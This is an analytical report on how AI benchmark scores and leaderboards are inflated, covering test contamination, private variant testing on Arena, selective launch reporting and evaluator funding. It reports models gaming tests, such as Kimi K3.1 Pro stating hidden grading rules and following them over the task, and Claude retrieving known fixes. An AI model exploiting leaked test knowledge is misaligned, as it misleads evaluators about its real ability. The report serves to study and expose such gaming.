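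Most of these benchmarks are old, and current leaderboards have dropped many of them. But ERNIE also recited 34.6% of GPQA-Main, the larger set that includes GPQA Diamond, which was in the Intelligence Index until September.

### Kimi's knowledge of hidden rules

Kimi K3.1 Pro currently leads Terminal-Bench 4.0 by four successes in 198 attempts. In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported that in 23.3% of its attempts, the model's output included grading rules that appear only in the benchmark's hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions. This never happened with its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro still followed the original rule.

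*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), which describes another agent benchmark, explains that the benchmark's hidden tests are not visible to the agent during a run but are public in the released dataset. Tests released this way can end up in training data.

Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with one attempt per task and an automatic judge:

| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
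| Hidden rules stated while solving a task | 9 of 63 tasks | 1 of 63 |
| Hidden rules stated when asked to list its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks | 6 of 66 |

Some of these could be good guesses. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and Kimi listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Many music textbooks give the standard ranges, so a well-trained model might produce them unaided. Guessing is a less likely explanation for Kimi's answer to a task about measuring radioactivity in food. There were physical reasons to apply a correction, but Kimi rejected it, citing an instruction that the task does not contain. Its answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

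Qin and colleagues don't measure how many of Kimi's successes depended on this knowledge, but the 9 of 63 tasks correspond to about 28 of the 198 attempts behind the leaderboard score. If knowing a hidden rule turned failure into success in one in seven of those 28, that would account for Kimi's entire lead. The lead was already small enough to be due to chance, and this possible advantage is a more specific reason to doubt Kimi's first place.

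### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can be so contaminated that its makers abandon it. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and in each one a model must fix a real bug in an open-source project. OpenAI published it in August 2024 after engineers checked 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and kept the sound ones. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

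One problem is that many of the tests were wrong. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required a particular function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that the task did not specify.

The other reason is contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models for memorized benchmark material, over up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did this when given only a task's ID number.

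The two faults make each other worse. About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are flawed. If a model without inside knowledge fails all of them, it can score at most 83.6%, and the record was already 80.9%. Near that ceiling, the easiest way to gain points is to know what the faulty tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record had risen in the previous six months. Its reasoning on one of them referred to a parameter as belonging to a later version of the software. A human expert on that software might have known this too, so even this example does not clearly distinguish contamination from ordinary expertise.

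OpenAI competes on the benchmark it retired, but its account is more credible because it published evidence against its own model. It recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because contamination there was rarer and milder. Cursor later found Claude retrieving known fixes on that benchmark, so a test with fairly little contamination can still be easy to exploit.

### The case of Motif 3

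In August 2026, accusations of benchmaxing became part of a dispute over public money in South Korea, where the government supports several teams building AI models from scratch and eliminates some at each stage. Motif Technologies, a startup with about 30 developers, joined after two of the original five teams had been eliminated. According to 서 (2026), in *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입"* ("Motif enters top three open-source models in global AI evaluation"), Motif built its model, Motif 3, in about five months on about 700 government-supplied chips.

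Motif 3 scored 47 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, while its rivals Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research scored 37, 35 and 31. Motif was eliminated, though, and all three rivals advanced.

The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points in the ministry's evaluation, according to 서 (2026) in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* ("An upset in the national project's global AI benchmark"). A state agency's own benchmark was worth 15, expert assessments 35 and user evaluations 25. The ministry explained that Motif had done somewhat worse than the others on usability and applicability, as Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*.

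The charge of benchmaxing arose from Motif's work with AfterQuery, an American company that finds a model's weak spots on benchmarks and supplies data and training methods to fix them. AfterQuery announced on LinkedIn that it had been Motif 3's "sole data partner" and highlighted the model's results on four benchmarks. Two of these, τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench 2.1, were in the index at the time, and a third had been in it earlier. In *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변* ("Head of eliminated Motif protests: 'not benchmaxing'") by 서 (2026), Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, said that AfterQuery sells data for many kinds of agent tasks, and that a generally useful model has to be able to do many kinds. He said the scores rose because the model had become a better agent. An unnamed industry source replied that Motif should publish its results from before and after it used the data.

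*Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) reports that Motif also filed a formal objection. The company requested detailed scores and the experts' criteria, and asked whether users had judged the models without seeing their names. It also complained that its 16-point lead over LG had shrunk to about 4 points in the ministry's scoring. That complaint is weak, because a 16-point lead on a 100-point scale equals 4 points on a 25-point scale. The question about names is a good one, since LG and SK Telecom are much better known in Korea than Motif.

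The published figures show that Motif could have lost without any penalty for benchmaxing. The gap between the best and worst team was 2.4 points in the expert assessments and 5 in the user evaluations. If the teams did about equally well on the state agency's benchmark, losing a little over 4 of those 7.4 points would have put Motif behind LG. Before the decision, a ministry official told 서 that the evaluation also looked at whether a model was over-optimised for particular tests, but the ministry did not give this as its reason.

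Neither the elimination nor the data deal settles whether Motif benchmaxed. Buying training data for agent tasks is normal, and Lim's explanation is the standard defence. But there was an easy way to check, because Artificial Analysis removed both τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench 2.1 from the index in September. If Motif 3 owed its lead to training for those two tests, it should lose more points in the new version than models that scored about the same in the old one.

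### Do rankings survive a new test?

Inflated scores matter less if they don't change how models rank, and the classic evidence that they don't comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks on which researchers had competed for years, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet one, but the models stayed in nearly the same order.

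The best models on the old tests also tended to lose the least accuracy on the new ones. If tuning to the test had produced their high scores, they should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and that years of competition had caused little overfitting to the old tests.

To see when this should hold, treat a score as ability plus inflation:

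A's lead over B = (A's ability − B's ability) + (A's inflation − B's inflation)

If two models' scores are inflated by the same amount, the gap between them doesn't change. The weaker model ranks higher only if its extra inflation exceeds the stronger model's real lead. In the image competitions, most models learned from the same fixed training set, so inflation could not differ much between them.

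Developers choose their own training data, and most don't publish it. Marking leaked benchmark questions wrong lowered the score of Tencent's base model by 1.3 points and Baidu's by 16.6. Those figures overstate how much leakage inflated the scores, but they suggest that the inflation can differ a lot between developers, and rankings are unreliable when it does.

Other results are mixed. Kimi K3.1 Pro stayed ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on MaxxBench even though both lost more than 13 points. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for half of SWE-bench Verified's tasks, and the new tests rejected about a fifth of the solutions checked. The top five agents lost 14.56 points on average, and all of the top 30 changed rank. When agents' scores are close, small changes are enough to move every one of them. The old top five finished fifth, first, eighth, third and sixth, so the old list was a reasonable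 guide to which agents were strong, but not to which was best.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single dimension of general capability dominates benchmark results, so a model that is far ahead on many tests will usually be ahead on a new one. Recht's finding therefore probably carries over to models that are far apart, or that come from the same developer and share most of their training data. It is little help in judging a lead of one or two points between rival companies' models.

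### What private test sets prevent

Artificial Analysis has responded by moving its index towards private test sets, whose questions or answers are withheld from the public and model developers. These sets made up 20% of the index in version 4.1, 40% in version 4.2 and 60% in version 5.0. The company said at version 4.2 that it wanted to make gaming harder.

The Artificial Analysis figure of 60% combines tests whose questions are private with tests where only the answers are. A developer can't train on private questions or use them to choose a checkpoint. If only the answers are private, as they were for the first CritPt, a developer can still see the questions and pay physicists to solve them. CritPt v2 removes that weakness from the index by using a private set of 40 questions.

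Developers can benchmax even when a test's questions are fully private, because they can learn its format and subject from its description and train on similar tasks. To test a closed model, testers also have to send the questions to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to keep them.

Tuning to public tests is one possible reason why open-weight models fell further behind in version 5.0. If it were the main reason, these models should lag most on private tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by at least 4.3 index points on FrontierCode and CritPt v2, which are private, but by 6.9 on Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, which are not part of the private share. Each pair has a total weight of 25%. Tuning to familiar tests may still have raised Kimi's earlier scores, but the use of private tests alone doesn't explain the new gap.

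Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from looking for mistakes in it. OpenAI found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because it had the tests, and the evidence about Kimi came from researchers who could compare the model's statements with Terminal-Bench's hidden rules. On a private test, a wrong answer key could go unnoticed unless the owner catches it. The owner also decides who sees the questions, and everyone else has to trust that no competitor has seen them.

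One partial solution is to publish a sample. For AA-Omniscience v1.1, Artificial Analysis released public questions matched to the private ones, so that models should score about the same on both. Outsiders can check the sample for errors. It can also help reveal whether a model has trained on the public questions, because the model should then do better on them than on the private ones, by a wider margin than its rivals do. This method doesn't detect training on the whole subject area, but in that case the gain in ability may well be real.

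In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes a broader rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". A leaderboard would have to publish its audit results, the unstated requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The owner of a private test could publish most of this without giving away the questions, but a list of the unstated requirements would be useful training material. An independent auditor could check those requirements in confidence. The owner could also release old questions after replacing them, which would let outsiders find past errors without helping anyone on the current test.

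## How do private testing and selective publication tilt a leaderboard?

In March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 unreleased variants competing on Arena, which reported the results to Meta privately. A developer in that position can release the variant with the best score and never mention the other 26. Even if all 27 scores were measured honestly, the published one will probably be too high.

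### The best of 27

Suppose that N variants are equally good, so their scores differ only through measurement error. If F(x) is the probability that one variant scores at most x, the probability that all N do is F(x)^N. On average, the best score then exceeds an ordinary one by

gain = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

With two or more variants and any error, the gain is positive, because F(x)^N is smaller than F(x) wherever F(x) lies between 0 and 1. If the errors follow a bell curve, the gain for a given N is a fixed multiple of the standard error. On Arena, the standard error of a rating from n votes is about 347/√n Elo points, assuming evenly matched opponents and no ties.

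| Variants tested | Gain in standard errors | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

A 22-point gain raises a model's predicted win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50% to only 53%, but it can move the model up several places where scores are close.

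Real variants usually differ in quality as well. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of s and the standard error is e, the best of 27 will score about 2 × √(s² + e²) above the average variant. A share of s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real, and the rest is luck. With 1,000 votes each, e is 11:

| Spread of true ratings (s) | Winner's lead over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
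| 0 | 22 points | 0 | 22 |
| 11 | 31 points | 16 | 16 |
| 22 | 49 points | 39 | 10 |

As the variants differ more in quality, the winning score overstates the model's ability by less, but the developer gains more from having tested so many. A user of the released model has reason to worry about the part of the lead that comes from luck, while a competitor who could submit only one variant has reason to object to the whole lead.

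### An audit of Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted Meta's variants as part of an audit covering January 2024 to April 2025. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena, and they write that the study grew out of their experience submitting models. The audit combined about 2 million battles (comparisons between two anonymous answers) with past leaderboards covering 243 public models from 42 developers.

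Arena's public data omit private variants, so the researchers collected another 5,864 battles from January to March 2025, asking each anonymous model who had made it. Arena discards votes after such a question, so this didn't distort the ratings. They attributed 27 variants to Meta and 10 to Google, and found none from academic labs. Meta had 16 more on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Models can be wrong about who made them, so the counts are approximate. Meta was also preparing for a launch during those months, which may partly explain its much higher count.

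Singh and colleagues submitted their own models to measure the benefit of private testing. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were roughly 20 points for the identical copies, so chance easily explains their 17-point gap. The 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so it probably reflects a real difference.

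The audit also found that a few companies received most of the data. The researchers estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of it, Google 19.2%, and those two together with Meta and Anthropic 62.8%. The 83 open-weight models received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models, whose developers also publish more about how they made them, received 8.9%. The other 119 models, which were closed, received 61.4%. The average closed model therefore got about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight one, a smaller gap than the one between the totals. Part of the cause was that Arena showed some models more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%.

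Developers can use this data to prepare for later votes because some prompts recur. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues tested how much such data could help by training three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training material came from Arena. They then used GPT-4o as a judge to compare the versions' answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

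| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The much-quoted gain of "up to 112%" is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%, or 26 percentage points. It doesn't mean a model's Arena rating could double. The researchers interpret the flat scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, as a sign that the gain is specific to Arena. This is only partly convincing, because a model could get much better at answering everyday requests without learning more facts. A test on conversations from another source would have distinguished between the two explanations.

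Finally, the audit found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ranking because users' requests change. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that left early keeps a rating based mostly on English prompts.

### Arena's reply

Arena disputed most of these findings, starting with the effect of private testing. It estimated the gain at about 11 Elo points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in. The first table above gives 14 points for this case, or about 12 if a third of the votes are ties. Arena's estimate is therefore sound for identical variants.

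Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, reporting about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points for ten in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that these numbers depended entirely on an assumed spread and that the simulation mixed luck with true differences between variants. Arena added that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

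The two estimates measure different things. A 50-point gain from testing 20 variants requires a spread of about 27 points in their scores. With 3,000 votes per variant, luck contributes only about 3 of the 50 points, so nearly all of the gain would come from real differences in how much voters like the variants. Arena is right that private testing adds little false inflation once a model has thousands of votes, but developers who test many variants can still gain far more than 11 points over those who test one, as Singh and colleagues argue.

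Arena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap. They do, but this doesn't answer the objection, because best-of-N selection picks whichever of two equal models scored higher by luck.

Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. Counting vision models, Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. This weakens the claim that Arena reserved private testing for a few favoured developers. But Arena also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear.

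The dispute about open models' share of the data is mostly about definitions. Arena put the share at 40.9% and objected to the researchers' figure of 8.8%, which covers only fully open-source models. When open-weight models are included, the researchers' own figure is 38.6%.

Arena's objection to the 112% figure is stronger. The experiment used ArenaHard, which has an LLM judge and no human votes, so it doesn't show what would happen on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation across many models does not establish that training for one test raises a model's score on the other by the same amount.

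Arena and its critics still disagree about whether a developer should be able to keep its losing scores private. Arena first responded that it publishes only the released model's score, which it said prevents companies from reporting just their highest result. This answer disappointed Willison, because a company can use the scores to choose which model to release. Arena has also defended its voters' influence on that choice. According to The Decoder, it wrote that if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". Singh and colleagues want every submitted variant's score to stay public. They presented the study at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2025, and their slides still listed private testing and "handpicking scores" as the first finding.

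### Llama 4 Maverick

Llama 4 is the best-known case of a developer tuning a model to Arena voters' preferences. Meta promoted an entry called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which was not the version people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for the public to inspect, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and tightened its policy.

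Surge AI says that the promoted version, when asked "what time is it?", replied at length with bullet points, bold text and emojis but never gave a straight answer. Surge AI also reports disagreeing with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it checked. It sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in making Arena look bad.

Luck was a minor issue here. More votes on the experimental version would have measured its appeal more precisely, but would have given no information about the model users got. The episode also weakens Arena's argument that choosing the voters' favourite benefits everyone. That argument holds only if the developer releases the favourite and voters reward qualities that matter outside Arena.

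### What Arena allows in 2026

Developers can still test several variants privately. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force this autumn, only the system's capacity limits how many. Arena tests each variant under an anonymous label until its rating stabilises, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws it. Only the developer receives the results. It also gets conversation data to help it improve its models. By contrast, once a public model's test begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score.

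The policy also allows unreleased models to take part in up to 80% of battles, since only 20% must be between public models.

Other rules have become stricter. A developer that wants a score at launch for a model still in early release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If they differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released model. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* already contained this rule, which covers the main problem with Llama 4.

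According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has also marked scores as "preliminary" since September 18, 2025, if the model was tested anonymously before release. The mark stays until the model has enough fresh votes. This rule is broader than the one Arena planned in its reply to Singh and colleagues, which applied only when a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel. But the reply set the threshold at 2,000 fresh votes, and the policy now requires only "enough".

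Votes cast after a model's release reduce the error from lucky pre-release votes but don't eliminate it. If Arena combines 3,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 from after it, 60% of the original error remains. Using only the later votes would remove all of it. Arena can do this, since in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast on or after July 1.

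### Selection in launch announcements

A launch announcement gives a developer more freedom than any leaderboard does, because the developer chooses the tests, the rivals and the settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 post announcing the model, has a table of 40 results. Only 27 of them include a model from another company, and Astra leads in 21 of those, ties in one and trails in five.

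Astra trails in five of the 27 rows: the Intelligence Index, Humanity's Last Exam, a coding index from Artificial Analysis and two versions of FrontierCode. It leads all five benchmarks that OpenAI charted at the top of the post. This is weak evidence of cherry-picking, because five rows drawn at random would all show Astra in front about a quarter of the time. OpenAI also deserves credit for printing the Intelligence Index result, which puts Astra behind three Claude models.

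The choice of rivals is harder to judge. Claude Fable 5.1, the strongest competitor on that index, has a score in only 17 of the 40 rows. OpenAI gives a good reason in a footnote for leaving the Fable models out of three biology and chemistry tests, which is that they refuse most of the questions. Most of the other gaps are unexplained, though Fable 5.1 was only days old.

According to the post, its scores are also "the maximum at any effort", which is another form of best-of-N selection. If four effort levels were equally good on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with three attempts per task, the best score would be about 3 points too high by chance. That is more than Astra's 2.1-point lead over Fable 5.1 on that test. If OpenAI chose the rivals' scores in the same way, much of this bias cancels out.

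Footnotes change the meaning of several other results. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 comes from OpenAI's own harness, not the standard one. On a test of recent software flaws, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, a sevenfold difference. According to the footnote, a turn limit held Sol back, and it scored 11.5% with fewer limits, which cuts the difference to about threefold.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 in November featured Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2系列* (2026) ("OpenAI releases the GPT-6.2 series"), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at about 5% of the cost. OpenAI also noted that Fable's score left out nine tasks completed with a fallback model, which takes over when the main model doesn't answer. For a health test in the September post, OpenAI had included the fallback's answers in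 Fable 5.1's score. Either approach is defensible, but they can give the same product different scores.

Fable 5.2 ranked above GPT-6.2 Astra on the Intelligence Index, but Artificial Analysis found that Astra led Terminal-Bench-Science, another result OpenAI had highlighted. The highlighted wins can therefore be real and still mislead readers about the overall ranking.

Anthropic makes similar choices. According to OpenAI's footnotes, Anthropic used three modifications to BenchCAD, a design test, and changed both tasks and grading on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, for the document accompanying Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI is a competitor, but it names the document, so readers can check the claim. In an older dispute, described by Reiter (2025), Alejandro Cuadron tested OpenAI's model o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got much lower scores than OpenAI had published. Reiter allows that OpenAI's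 changes to the set-up might be justified, but argues that they made comparison with other systems meaningless.

### Disclosure rules that would help

The simplest remedy for Arena is to rate a released model only on votes cast after its release. The developer has already chosen which version to release by then, so the luck that influenced the choice doesn't affect the new votes. The drawback is a short wait for a reliable score.

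This would not show how much a developer gained by choosing among variants that really differed. For that, Arena would have to publish the number of variants and their scores. Developers may object to exposing unfinished products, but a list of ratings without names would be enough. Singh and colleagues also propose limiting each developer to a set number of variants at a time, such as three. Going from 27 variants to three would cut the expected advantage by more than half, provided the developer could not test one batch after another.

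Developers could show results for every effort level in their launch posts, or commit to one level before testing. They could also run all models in the same harness and explain each missing score. Using the same benchmarks from one launch to the next would make it obvious when a developer dropped an unflattering one.

None of these rules would stop a developer from training a model to please Arena's voters, because that training would raise the model's score just as much in new votes.

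## Who pays for the tests, and does the money change the results?

Developers choose which scores to publish, and they pay some of the organisations that measure them. Artificial Analysis and Arena both sell testing to AI companies, and Epoch AI has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. No known study measures whether this money changes AI scores. The best evidence comes from one well-documented case, the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and from the bond market, where researchers compared ratings before and after a change in who paid for them.

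### Customers, investors and donors

Artificial Analysis publishes its rankings for free and sells related services. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview, the founders George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith say that large companies subscribe to reports that help them choose AI systems, and that companies that build AI pay for private benchmarking of their own products. Artificial Analysis charges small organisations $417 a month per user and negotiates prices with larger ones.

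Artificial Analysis also sells help with launches. Its *State of AI Q3 2025* (2025) offers "trusted performance metrics, brand assets, and independent validation" to companies launching AI products, and the company invites model developers to get in touch about launch support. A developer can therefore be a customer when its new model enters the ranking. Hill-Smith says that nobody pays to be on the website, and under the company's written policy providers cannot buy results, changes of method or a listing. The logos on its website belong to organisations that have publicly cited its work, so they don't reveal which developers are customers.

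Some of Artificial Analysis's investors have ties to companies it ranks. The backers it lists include Nat Friedman, Andrew Ng and Adam D'Angelo. The recruiting site Standout puts the total raised at $3.5 million and lists the backers' affiliations, including Meta for Friedman, Amazon for Ng and OpenAI for D'Angelo. Shawn Wang, who conducted the podcast interview under the name swyx, is also a backer, so he was not a disinterested interviewer, although he asked reasonable questions.

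Arena has raised about 70 times as much. Two researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, founded it in 2023. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports that the $150 million round followed a $100 million one in May 2025. Its investors include the university system's asset management arm and several large venture capital firms. The free leaderboard brings in no revenue, so Arena needs another source of income to give investors a return on their $250 million. LMArena's *New Product* announced one, a paid evaluation service for enterprises, model labs and developers. Arena therefore sells to the companies it ranks, and its investors need those sales to grow.

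Epoch AI is a nonprofit that lives mostly on donations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more, and those with stated amounts add up to about $50 million since June 2022. About 96% came from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving. The page also names companies that Epoch AI has worked with, but without the amounts:

| Company | Work listed |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | developing FrontierMath; an audit of its data; a verifier for a newer set of problems |
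| Google DeepMind | a joint report; model evaluations; testing a mathematics system on FrontierMath |
| xAI | model evaluations |
| Anthropic | a small pilot for a new benchmark |

Outsiders can't work out how much of Epoch AI's income depends on the companies it evaluates. Epoch AI discloses that it holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio.

Academic benchmarks depend on developers in a smaller way. Hacker News user ofirpress, whose username matches the name of Ofir Press, one of the academics behind SWE-bench, wrote that developers sometimes give a benchmark's makers free credits for testing, but usually only once the benchmark is popular. Another user replied that the credits also let the developer identify the tester's account.

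The companies that write the tests have commercial interests of their own. Surge AI, which made GDP.pdf, and Scale AI, which produced HLE-Diamond with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, both sell data and evaluation services to AI developers. Cognition, which made FrontierCode, sells Devin, a coding agent that competes with OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding products. These three tests make up 30% of version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis gave FrontierCode 2.0 a weight of 15% on the day Cognition launched it, before other researchers had time to look for problems. Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, so Cognition doesn't control the scores, but Cognition chose the tasks and knows what they contain.

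### The FrontierMath case

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, many of which take a specialist hours or days. When Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2%. On December 20, OpenAI reported that its model o3 had scored just over 25%. Epoch AI disclosed the same day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but did not disclose that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions.

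That came out in January 2025, after a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the connection. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it earlier.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and solutions, except that it would receive only the questions for a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor. It requested that permission before the November announcement and received it shortly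 before the o3 launch.

Although the contract limited what Epoch AI could disclose, Epoch AI says it was always free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and that it failed to do so consistently. Some of them might have declined to write problems for a developer's private use if they had known.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept this promise, it could use the problems to compare versions of a model during development, unless the agreement prohibited that too. The other safeguard, the holdout set, was not ready. Besiroglu's first reply could give the impression that it already existed, according to bruce, who collected the statements on the Effective Altruism Forum.

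In April 2025 Epoch AI ran its own test of the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%, well below the December figure (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). The gap is weak evidence about whether access to the problems helped. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for such gaps: OpenAI may have used a better harness, it may have let the model compute for longer, and it tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

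Comparing the problems OpenAI can see with the ones it can't is more informative. Tiers 1 to 3 are the original problems, and Tier 4 is a harder set added later. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* explains that OpenAI has all 290 private questions in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it has 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20 entirely. Together with Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the post gives these results:

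| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved among held-out problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should do better on the problems in the first column. In Tier 4 they did worse on those problems all three times, and Epoch AI concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was no evidence of overfitting. That conclusion is reasonable, but the held-out problems may be easier, which would hide an advantage.

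In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the held-out problems. With only 53 held-out problems, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about −4 to +25 points, so the data fit anything from no advantage to a large one. Even a gap of zero would not rule out an advantage, because OpenAI has the held-out questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them.

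A rival's model would make a good control, because only OpenAI has access:

advantage from access = (OpenAI model's score on visible problems − its score on held-out problems) − (the same difference for a rival's model)

Suppose OpenAI's model scores 30 points lower on the visible problems and a rival's model scores 40 points lower. The visible problems are then probably harder, and OpenAI's model does 10 points better on them than the rival's results would predict. With only 48 problems, comparing two models would be too noisy, so the test would need many models from several companies.

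Since January 2025, Epoch AI has begun stating OpenAI's funding and exclusive access on the benchmark's page, and it disclosed in its GPT-5.4 post that it had tested the model before release. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. OpenAI's money may have helped with this work, since Epoch AI lists a 2026 data audit among its work for the company. But before the corrections, OpenAI was the only developer that could have looked through the solutions and noticed which ones were wrong.

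Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a newer benchmark of problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. A program checks each proposed solution. OpenAI paid for work on this project too, but no answer key exists for it to receive. However, the benchmark separates models only when one of them solves an open problem.

### Where money could affect a ranking

A sponsor can influence a ranking without changing any scores, by paying for tests in a field where its models are strong. OpenAI's models have done especially well in mathematics, and OpenAI paid for a mathematics benchmark that is included in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which probably leans towards that field. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was trying to improve its rank, and it may have paid for the benchmark because hard mathematics tests were scarce in 2024. But if only one developer commissions tests,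 the tests as a whole will tend to reflect that developer's priorities, even if each one is fair.

A company that buys private benchmarking can see a weak result before launch and then tune the model, pick another version or delay the release. Testing private variants on Arena gives it much the same benefit. Smaller developers may not be able to afford private benchmarking. Nobody has published data on how far these services raise the scores of the companies that buy them.

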